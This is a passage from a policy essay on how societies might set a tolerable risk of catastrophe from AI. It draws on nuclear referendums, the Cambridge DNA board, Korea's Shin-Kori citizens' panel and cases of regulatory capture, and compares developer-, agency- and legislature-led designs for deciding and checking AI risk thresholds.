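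Polls are good evidence that many people want more caution than they expect from AI companies, but they are little help in deciding whether the tolerated risk of catastrophe should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

### Two votes on nuclear power

By 1978 Austria had built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and parliament had passed a law to start it up. In a referendum on 5 November on whether the law should take effect, 50.5 per cent voted no, a majority of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the reactor.

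Kreisky stayed in office and respected the result, and Zwentendorf never produced nuclear power. In December parliament banned nuclear power stations, and in 1999 it put the ban into the constitution.

Sweden's vote, in March 1980, was only advisory. The parties had agreed to it after the accident at Three Mile Island, and they put three options on the ballot:

| Option | What would happen to the reactors | Share of votes |
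|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use up to twelve, then phase them out as electricity needs allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with more public ownership and energy saving | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Build no more and close the six in operation within ten years | 38.7% |

No option on the ballot would have kept nuclear power indefinitely. Lines 1 and 2 were also so similar that the result can be read either as a narrow win for Line 2 or as a 58 per cent majority for running twelve reactors.

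Parliament then set a 2010 deadline for closing the last reactor. By 2010, only two of the twelve had closed, and that summer parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

The Austrian decision lasted longer partly because it was binding and concerned whether to start a single plant. Neither country asked voters how safe a reactor had to be. A referendum on AI would work best on a clear choice like Austria's, such as whether to permit systems that design their own successors. A ballot that asked voters to choose between risk limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million would run into the problem Karger described, and nobody could ask voters what they meant.

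### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard University was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Critics feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Federal guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained such organisms, and Harvard's would be a P3.

Biologists had already debated the hazards, mostly among themselves, at a conference at Asilomar, California. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that Cambridge politicians turned the issue into one of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad powers. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the scientists at a hearing to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). In July the council voted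 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

The council also wanted a board to review the research. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had picked its members. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were divided over the hazards and most had preconceived views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would try to sway the neutral members. He approached residents from different walks of life. Because he did not choose them by lot, the board was a forerunner of the mini-public rather than a true example.

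The board's eight voting members included a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a physician and a former mayor. The health commissioner, who was the first chair, gave up his vote to avoid a possible conflict of interest. According to Cambridge Day, the members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, put the testimony at 75 hours.

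The board recommended allowing the research under conditions stricter than the federal ones. P3 experiments had to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Institutions had to test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any that survived in laboratory workers. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a colleague who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's only reservation was that the conditions would have been safe enough even for P4 experiments.

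The board could only advise. In February 1977 the mayor proposed a complete ban, and when that failed, the council adopted the board's conditions by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set a fine of $200 a day for violations and let the health commissioner close a laboratory. It also banned any experiment that needed stronger containment than the board had considered.

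The members expressed their tolerance as a list of safeguards rather than choosing an acceptable probability of an outbreak. Laypeople could discuss the safeguards one at a time with the scientists who would have to use them, but nobody could say afterwards how much risk the safeguards left.

In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). By then biologists were less worried, and federal officials had begun to relax their guidelines. The local rules didn't drive the industry away. Scheffler found that biotechnology companies came to value the rules because they made sudden public opposition less likely, and ninety communities around Boston had similar rules by 2024.

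### The Shin-Kori panel

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to move the country away from nuclear power. He suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were nearly 30 per cent complete and had cost about $1.4 billion. After protests, he left the decision to a citizens' panel. The government promised to accept whatever the panel recommended, according to *South Korea to push ahead with nuclear power plants* (2017).

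Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, describes the procedure. A committee surveyed about 20,000 people and found 5,981 willing to take part. It drew 500 of these by lot, balanced by age, gender and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. They could watch video lectures and had 15 days to study a 70-page book. Supporters and opponents of the reactors each wrote a chapter of the book, and the committee reversed the order of the chapters in half the copies. Independent experts checked the numbers but not the arguments. The participants then met for three days in October to question both sides and talk in groups of nine or ten.

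In the final survey 59.5 per cent wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent wanted to abandon them. The committee had asked the same people before and during the process, also offering them the option of being undecided:

| Survey | Finish | Abandon | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the three-day meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

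Support for finishing the reactors rose by about 21 points, mainly because undecided people reached a view. Of those who had an opinion at the start, 57 per cent already favoured finishing them, so the balance between the two sides moved by only 2 or 3 points.

However, 53 per cent of the panel wanted South Korea to use less nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5 per cent wanted to keep its share the same. Moon accepted both results. He ordered work to resume on the two reactors and said that the government would allow no new ones. His successor, elected in 2022, reversed the policy on new reactors.

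The regulator had approved the reactors in 2016, before the panel met, so the panel's members could start from an official safety judgement and concentrate on whether the remaining risk was worth taking. This is close to the division between estimating a risk and deciding how much risk to tolerate, although the panel approved one project and did not set a limit for future ones.

### Public panels on AI

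AI companies have paid for some of the largest public consultations on AI. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave, but said it did not intend the results to be binding for the time being. Other exercises paired companies or governments with outside organisers.

| Exercise | Participants | Who set the question | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
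| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | The two organisers | Principles for a chatbot |
| OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | The two organisers | Which AI risks matter most |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta, with Stanford University | How chatbots should treat users |
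| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people chosen by lot | Connected by Data, a campaign group | Response to the debates around the Bletchley Park summit |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Belgian government | The future of AI in the European Union |

The first two were online exercises without the long deliberation of a mini-public. But Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles its participants favoured, which is more than most organisers have done with their results.

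None of these exercises asked people how large a chance of catastrophe a developer may take, and none could stop a model's release. OpenAI's consultation on risks came closest to asking this, but ranking biological weapons above job losses doesn't show how much risk of either is tolerable. A company that chooses the question can also consult the public about how a chatbot should talk to users and keep the decision about dangerous models for itself.

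### Objections to panels

Many scientists doubted that the Cambridge board could understand the subject. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member, called the outcome a counter-example to the belief that citizens cannot grasp a technically complex debate. It is a good counter-example, but the board started with detailed guidelines from federal experts and tightened them. An AI panel would start with much less, and its members could not check for themselves whether a model helps people make a pathogen.

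The case for a panel is stronger if specialists estimate the risk. *Why deliberative polling?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article on the Korean panel, asks whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone. The way a risk is presented can also affect specialists' judgments. In an experiment published in 2000, Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. Forty-one per cent refused when told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, but only 21 per cent refused when told that the patient had a 20 per cent chance of committing violence. Panel members have time to see the same risk in both forms and discuss why their reactions changed.

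Organisers can steer a panel through the question they give it. The Korean participants had to judge two partly built reactors on which the country had already spent heavily, and the essay *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* criticised the result. Other commentators complained that stopping work before the panel met had put pressure on it to reject the reactors. Organisers can reduce the problem by having opponents agree on the question in advance and by letting members call their own witnesses, as the Cambridge board could, but they can't eliminate it because somebody still has to set the agenda.

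Voters cannot remove panel members. In Cambridge this mattered little, since nine elected councillors enacted the conditions and had to defend them. A president who promises to obey a panel gives it more power but also gains an excuse for breaking a campaign pledge. If he makes no promise, the result may not last. Japan held a similar exercise on nuclear power in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident. Support for abandoning nuclear power rose from 32.6 per cent to about 47 per cent during the exercise, according to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*. The government adopted a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s but lost an election that December, and its successor dropped the goal.

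A national panel also leaves out most of the people whom AI could harm. *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (The Diplomat, 2017) criticised even the South Korean process for neglecting residents near the plant. In Cambridge, the chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee asked why anyone should talk only about the city. If an organism escaped, he said, "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to play down the city's claim to decide, but his remark also supports consulting people worldwide.

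Organisers could draw a panel by lot from the whole world, and about four of every 100 members would be American. The Global Assembly on climate change did roughly this in 2021, with 100 people from many countries, but no government had agreed to follow its advice. Future people are harder to include. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents in 2015 to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060. Those residents gave more weight to long-term needs, though they were still guessing what people in 2060 would want.

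### Choosing a tolerance by comparison

A panel could choose how long to wait for a new model rather than pick an arbitrary probability. The Australian survey asked one such question, about a ten-year delay, and organisers could ask a series of them. Suppose a new model would speed up the discovery of medicines, but specialists put its yearly chance of causing a million deaths at 1 in 1,000, and each year of further safety work would cut that chance tenfold. Members would then choose how many years to wait. Coin tosses can help them picture the probabilities.

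| Years of delay | Yearly chance | Chance over 80 years | About as likely as tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 13 | 4 heads in a row |
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 7 heads in a row |
| Two | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 10 heads in a row |
| Three | 1 in a million | 1 in 12,500 | 14 heads in a row |

Members would first hear what harm each year of delay would do, including how many patients might die waiting for the medicines. They would then vote separately on a first, second and third year of delay. If most accepted two years but refused a third, they would have chosen a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 a year for this size of catastrophe and these benefits.

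The starting point might influence the answer, so half of the small groups could begin with a three-year delay and decide whether to shorten it. If those groups ended at 1 in a million while the others ended at 1 in 100,000, the organisers should publish both figures rather than an average. They could also repeat the exercise with 1,000 deaths, or with a model that only makes office work faster, to find out how much the tolerance depends on the harm and the benefit. Comparisons with aircraft and reactors would be a useful check if the organisers matched the number of deaths and the period.

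The specialists' assumptions would still affect the result. If each year of safety work only halved the risk, three years would cut it to 1 in 8,000, and members who were willing to wait two years for a hundredfold reduction might prefer to release the model at once or not at all.

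## Regulatory capture and the dependence of overseers on developers

Citizens' panels, regulators and judges all need specialists to estimate how dangerous an AI model is. Many of the best-qualified specialists work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. An overseer that relies on developers for facts, money or staff may come to judge risk as they do. At worst this leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions favour the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's.

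### A test for capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count an outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it.

Suppose an agency plans to require safeguards that fail against no more than 1 attacker in 100. A developer points out that the test counts harmless answers as failures, and the agency corrects the test. The developer has influenced the rule and gained from it, but the public has lost nothing. If the agency instead loosens the limit to 10 in 100 because its staff made a mistake, the public is worse off, but nobody has captured the agency. It is probably capture if the agency loosens the limit because the developer complained that the stricter one would delay a product.

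The first condition is hard to apply to a risk tolerance, because no tolerance is factually correct. Wei and colleagues asked American and European policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. A stated tolerance at least provides a benchmark. If a legislature sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year and the agency's tests let through models with a risk of 1 in 1,000, outsiders can see the gap and ask who argued for those tests. If the law prohibits only "unreasonable risk", a lenient agency can answer that it is interpreting the word "unreasonable".

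To test the second condition, investigators have to work out what the agency would have decided without the industry's influence. They rarely get the documents they need until after a disaster, so the best-known cases come from accident inquiries. Captured agencies that happened to avoid a disaster are probably missing from the record.

### Money and careers

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a three-month oil spill. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also leased out drilling sites and collected billions of dollars a year in royalties, so a safety rule that slowed drilling would have reduced the agency's revenue collections.

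Some inspectors also had conflicts of interest. A month after the explosion, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and reported no violations.

Most of the misconduct dated from before 2007, and a different office oversaw the BP well, so the misconduct doesn't prove that capture caused the spill. The evidence that industry influenced the rules is more relevant. In 1991 the agency proposed requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems. The industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the agency didn't make the systems compulsory until October 2010. But the agency was also short of staff and engineering expertise, which Congress could have paid for.

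### Control of information

A regulator can also lose control of a decision because the company chooses what to tell it. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically on a signal from a single sensor. Faulty signals led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of the flight-control software MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test, which it had no legal duty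 to share. In the test, its own pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay he found "catastrophic", whereas federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

Boeing's control of information affected which risk limit applied. The one-in-a-billion limit covers only failures that engineers class as catastrophic. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", for which guidance allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours, or 10,000 times as often. A much more dangerous design therefore passed without any change to the official tolerance.

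The committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". The withheld test is not good evidence of capture, because a company can also deceive an independent regulator. Stronger evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own safety experts at Boeing's request, although those disputes involved other design features. In a draft internal survey, 43 per cent of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

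### Shared outlook

Officials can also favour an industry because they sincerely share its outlook. After the March 2011 tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, the Japanese parliament appointed a commission. After 900 hours of hearings, it concluded that the relationship between the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture, as Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports.

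The regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials and companies believed that a severe accident would not happen in Japan. They also feared that stricter rules would imply that existing plants were unsafe, which could help opponents in court. In one case the commission described, a separate government safety body had told operators that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of all electric power, which the tsunami later caused. The body then asked the operators to write the justification.

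TEPCO also controlled information. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could reach a plant designed for less than 6, but the company gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. Still, the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all power, and it did not order TEPCO to act. A ban on gifts or a rule about future jobs would not have changed that.

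### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

These inquiries show how overseers failed, but not how much a particular reform would have helped. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested one such reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to commission yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a thorough audit would have cost an estimated 20,000 to 40,000, based on official charges. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

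The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Independent engineers repeated a randomly chosen fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

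Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The reform cut such reports by 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent of audits. A fuller account of the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives figures for soot and dust that make the pattern visible. It counts readings just inside the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it:

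| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just inside the limit | Independent readings just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

The same auditors reported more accurately under the reformed system than under the original one, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest people. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an accurate report.

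The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The old safeguards had clearly not been enough. Gujarat already required auditors to have technical degrees and renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off those who cheated. California's new register and independence rules for AI auditors are similar, and they leave developers free to choose and pay the auditor.

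### Industry influence on AI policy

Most of the evidence on AI concerns attempts at influence. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, participants described companies setting the agenda, for instance by warning that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in ten, and withholding or selectively releasing information in nine. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

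Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak regulation, or none, more than rules designed to shut out competitors. These impressions predate California's and New York's frontier AI laws and don't show how much companies changed any particular decision.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and see a growing threat to the rule of law in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they searched news articles about major AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage can show what companies tried, but it is a poor guide to how often they succeeded.

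California's SB 1047 shows how hard the test is to apply. Industry criticism probably helped soften the bill's standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Whether the change harmed the public depends on how much more risk "reasonable care" would have allowed, and nobody had estimated the risk allowed under either standard.

### Evaluators, staff and a developer's bill

Independent evaluators need access to a model before its release, and developers can usually refuse it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. But when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. METR disclosed these terms, and they don't imply that OpenAI changed any finding. Still, an evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a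 reason to soften its criticism.

The bill that Anthropic drafted would give evaluators a part in deciding when the government may seek to halt a model. AI companies might pay these evaluators' salaries, according to a Politico report relayed by Truthout, and this could become a problem. In Gujarat the damage seems to have come from each plant hiring its own auditor. If developers paid a levy into a common fund and the Commerce Department assigned the evaluators, developers would pay for the evaluations without choosing who did them. The Gujarat experiment doesn't quite prove that this would work, because its central pool was funded by research money rather than a levy on the plants.

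A company that drafts the law meant to regulate it can shape that law in its own favour. Anthropic replied that the bill contained proposals it had been advocating to lawmakers since June. Unless Congress adopts the text, the draft is only an attempt at influence and doesn't meet the first condition for capture. If Congress did adopt it, critics would still need to show that a particular provision protected the public less than the law Congress would otherwise have passed.

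People also move between AI companies and the bodies that examine their models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic the following year. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments would struggle to test frontier models without people who have worked at AI companies.

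Research on other agencies suggests that the hope of a job in industry can make officials either more lenient or stricter. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms defending its targets tended to have been more aggressive enforcers, perhaps to display their skill. An AI evaluator could similarly impress a future employer by finding a flaw everyone else had missed.

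### Rules that favour established companies

Many critics of AI regulation worry that large developers will welcome safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The economist George Stigler gave the classic version of this argument in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to AI, warning that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome.

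Compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.025 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. California's revenue threshold for publishing a framework protects small companies, but it would also exempt one that built an equally dangerous model.

There is less evidence that large developers seek such rules to block rivals. Using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, and one expert thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, concedes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such protection. He worries more that other groups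 threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, would sway the regulator. Their influence would also distort the tolerance for risk, though probably towards blocking useful models.

A company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it hoped to sell substitutes. The limits served DuPont's interests and protected the ozone layer. Opponents of regulation can also exploit suspicion of big companies. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industry interests that complain of capture to defeat a rule. In either case, the rule's merit depends on how much risk it would leave and how much it would cost.

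### What is known about remedies

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research, stricter disclosure and better access for civil society. These proposals are sensible, but the interviews did not test them. There is much better evidence for changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor.

A government could copy the Gujarat scheme by assigning AI evaluators at random and having a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. If the second team got past a model's safeguards far more often than the first, officials would know something was wrong. But few organisations can test a frontier model well, so the same evaluators would keep meeting the same companies. Repeating the tests would also check only their results. If the first team estimated the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, the second team's tests would not reveal whether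 the true figure was 1 in 10,000.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. A similar duty would require AI developers to disclose unfavourable test results, which they now have little reason to share. A company could still hide a result, but doing so would be illegal.

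Governments have also separated the promotion of an industry from its safety regulation. The United States broke up the Minerals Management Service after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In 2012 Japan created a nuclear regulator outside the economy ministry and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. One refusal is modest evidence of independence, but the regulator was willing to impose a serious cost on the industry.

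More frequent inspection alone is a less promising remedy. In a second part of the Gujarat experiment, retired government engineers helped raise inspections from about two to four a year per plant. They cited more plants for violations, but the preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* show no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. Testing more AI models could likewise do little to reduce risk if nobody has the power to act on a bad result.

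## Dividing the decision among several institutions

Setting a tolerance involves six tasks: proposing a level, deciding on it, translating it into tests, judging whether a model meets it, checking that judgement and revising the level. These tasks can be divided among several institutions. For example, a legislature can vote on a limit without knowing how to test a model, and leave the testing to developers. An industry that captures one regulator then gains less, because that regulator makes only part of the decision.

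The argument for dividing the decision is that an institution may be suited to one part of it but not another. The difficulty is that institutions may disagree. If a developer thinks a model is safe enough and a government scientist doesn't, one institution must have the final say, and the public then lives with the risk that institution accepts. The most important part of a plan for dividing the decision is therefore naming that institution.

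### Who experts think should set thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put the question to experts in autumn 2024. The team came from the University of Oxford, GovAI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI advisers, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). About 127 of them rated each of the five statements on who should set thresholds:

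| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected leaving thresholds to companies and were mildly against leaving them to governments. Only the panels won clear support. These would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by AI, so they are not mini-publics. Experts could have agreed with the statement about panels whether they wanted ministers to decide after hearing everyone or every member to have an equal vote. None of the five statements distinguished legislatures from agencies or covered what happens if a panel's members disagree.

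*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set thresholds. "Third parties" is a vague term that could mean a regulator or a private auditor.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues had clearer preferences about who should verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They preferred accredited third parties (+1.28) to state bodies (+0.89) or the companies themselves (+0.79). They also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (+1.54). Yet they valued advice from AI companies (+1.12) slightly more than advice from the people most affected (+1.04), and much more than advice from the general public (+0.66). Some worried that the public lacks technical knowledge, but that is a stronger reason to exclude the public from testing models than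 from choosing a tolerance.

### Proposals for sharing the work

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre, brought together experts to discuss risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm, each with its own safeguards. In *Risk Tiers* (2025), Caputo, Campos and colleagues conclude that public deliberation and governments should settle how much risk society accepts. Companies would do most of the technical work, and government AI safety institutes would supply information about threats, because developers are badly placed to survey terrorist groups.

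Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to apply a risk level once society has chosen it. A company could have a "risk budget" and pick whichever safeguards keep it within the budget most cheaply, or a regulator could prescribe the safeguards for each tier. Prescribed safeguards may be better while the science is immature. A budget gives companies more influence over the actual risk, since they would also estimate how well their chosen safeguards work. The participants agreed that the present mix of company, government and outside control was probably not the best, but they left open what should replace it.

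*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They find that in those industries public agencies define acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet it. AI companies define acceptable risk themselves and, when the report appeared, had no duty to demonstrate safety before release. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of good practice.

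The paper is right about the burden of proof, but it draws too sharp a contrast over who defines the tolerable level of risk. It presents the American limit on reactor core damage as a requirement, although the NRC treats its safety goals as guidance. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft began with engineers. AI most clearly lacks an authority that can refuse permission, whoever first proposes the number.

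A government standards body or an industry forum could also define thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues list standards bodies, developers, researchers and affected members of the public, but not legislatures or regulators, as best placed to work out how criteria for accepting risk should relate to harm. Caputo and colleagues say only that some "governmental or industry-level standardization" might help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) surveys the thresholds developers already use, which makes them easier to compare. But a forum of developers would share its members' conflict of interest, and a government body's engineers would have no special authority to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

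*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum and a shared way to measure it. Outsiders could immediately use these to compare companies, but nobody could enforce the minimum until a government created an oversight body with that power. For automated AI research, a model would reach the proposed threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for three months. Anterola and colleagues derived this from the least demanding threshold the leading companies already had. Companies could easily accept it, but only because it makes their own tolerance the common minimum.

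### Three designs

These proposals, together with the citizens' panels tried elsewhere, suggest three ways to assign the six acts.

| Act | Developer-led, with disclosure | Agency-led, with licensing | Legislature-led, with a citizens' panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a level | Developer's safety staff | Agency's scientists | Panel, using specialists' estimates |
| Decide it | Chief executive or board | Agency head, after public comment | Legislature, by a vote |
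| Translate it into tests | Developer | Agency | Government AI institute |
| Judge a model | Developer | Agency, on the developer's evidence | Developer |
| Check the judgement | Evaluator paid by the developer | Government AI institute, and courts on appeal | Government AI institute, and a judge if it disagrees with the developer |
| Revise the level | Developer, with published reasons | Agency | Legislature, after a new panel |

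The developer-led design resembles the laws of California and New York, and the agency-led design resembles nuclear licensing. Cambridge, Massachusetts, used something close to the legislature-led design when its city council enacted the conditions a citizens' board had recommended for DNA research. Licensed private regulators could take over much of the testing under any of the three designs.

### A hard case

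Suppose the limit in every design is a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A developer wants to release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point if its safeguards fail, and tests show that they fail in 0.5 per cent of attempts. The developer expects one serious attempt every ten years, so it estimates the added risk at 1 in 200,000 a year, and the evaluator it pays agrees.

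A government AI institute accepts the test results but has secret intelligence suggesting one attempt a year, so it estimates the risk at 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. Officials can't publish the intelligence without exposing their sources. A rival will release an equally capable model within a month.

Under the developer-led arrangement, the chief executive makes the final decision and can do so within days. The institute can brief staff who have security clearance, but it can only advise. The developer may argue that waiting achieves little, because attackers will soon have the rival's model.

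If an attack follows, victims can sue and the board can dismiss the chief executive. The state could fine the company for breaking its own framework, but probably not if the framework never specified whose estimate of attacks to use. A developer's criteria may also be secret. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic kept a list of worrying weapons-related abilities that it shared only with selected organisations. Publishing the list might help attackers, so the secrecy may be justified, but it prevents the public from judging whether the company followed its criteria.

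In an agency-led system, the head of the agency makes the final decision, subject to court review, and the developer cannot release the model without a licence. If the law allows 60 days for a decision, it may come a month after a rival's planned release. But a domestic rival would need a licence too, which removes most of the pressure to hurry.

The agency can examine both the intelligence and the developer's confidential tests. It can also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly, as Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But it needs enough staff to do this. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that argues for compulsory vetting, puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at $15 million and calls this too little to assess models systematically.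 An agency with so little money might end up relying on the developer's own analysis.

If the agency wrongly grants the licence, legislators can question the agency's head, and the president may be able to dismiss that person. American law generally prevents victims from suing the federal government over policy judgements of this kind. If the agency wrongly refuses the licence, patients who would have benefited from the model may never find out, so officials will hear much more about wrongly granted licences than wrongly refused ones.

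**Legislature-led.** The legislature has already voted on the limit, but neither it nor the panel of citizens chosen by lot can settle a dispute over one model in a month. Cambridge's board needed four months, and officials could hardly show the panel secret intelligence. The dispute therefore goes to a judge, who hears the evidence in private and can temporarily block the release within a day or so. A full ruling may take months.

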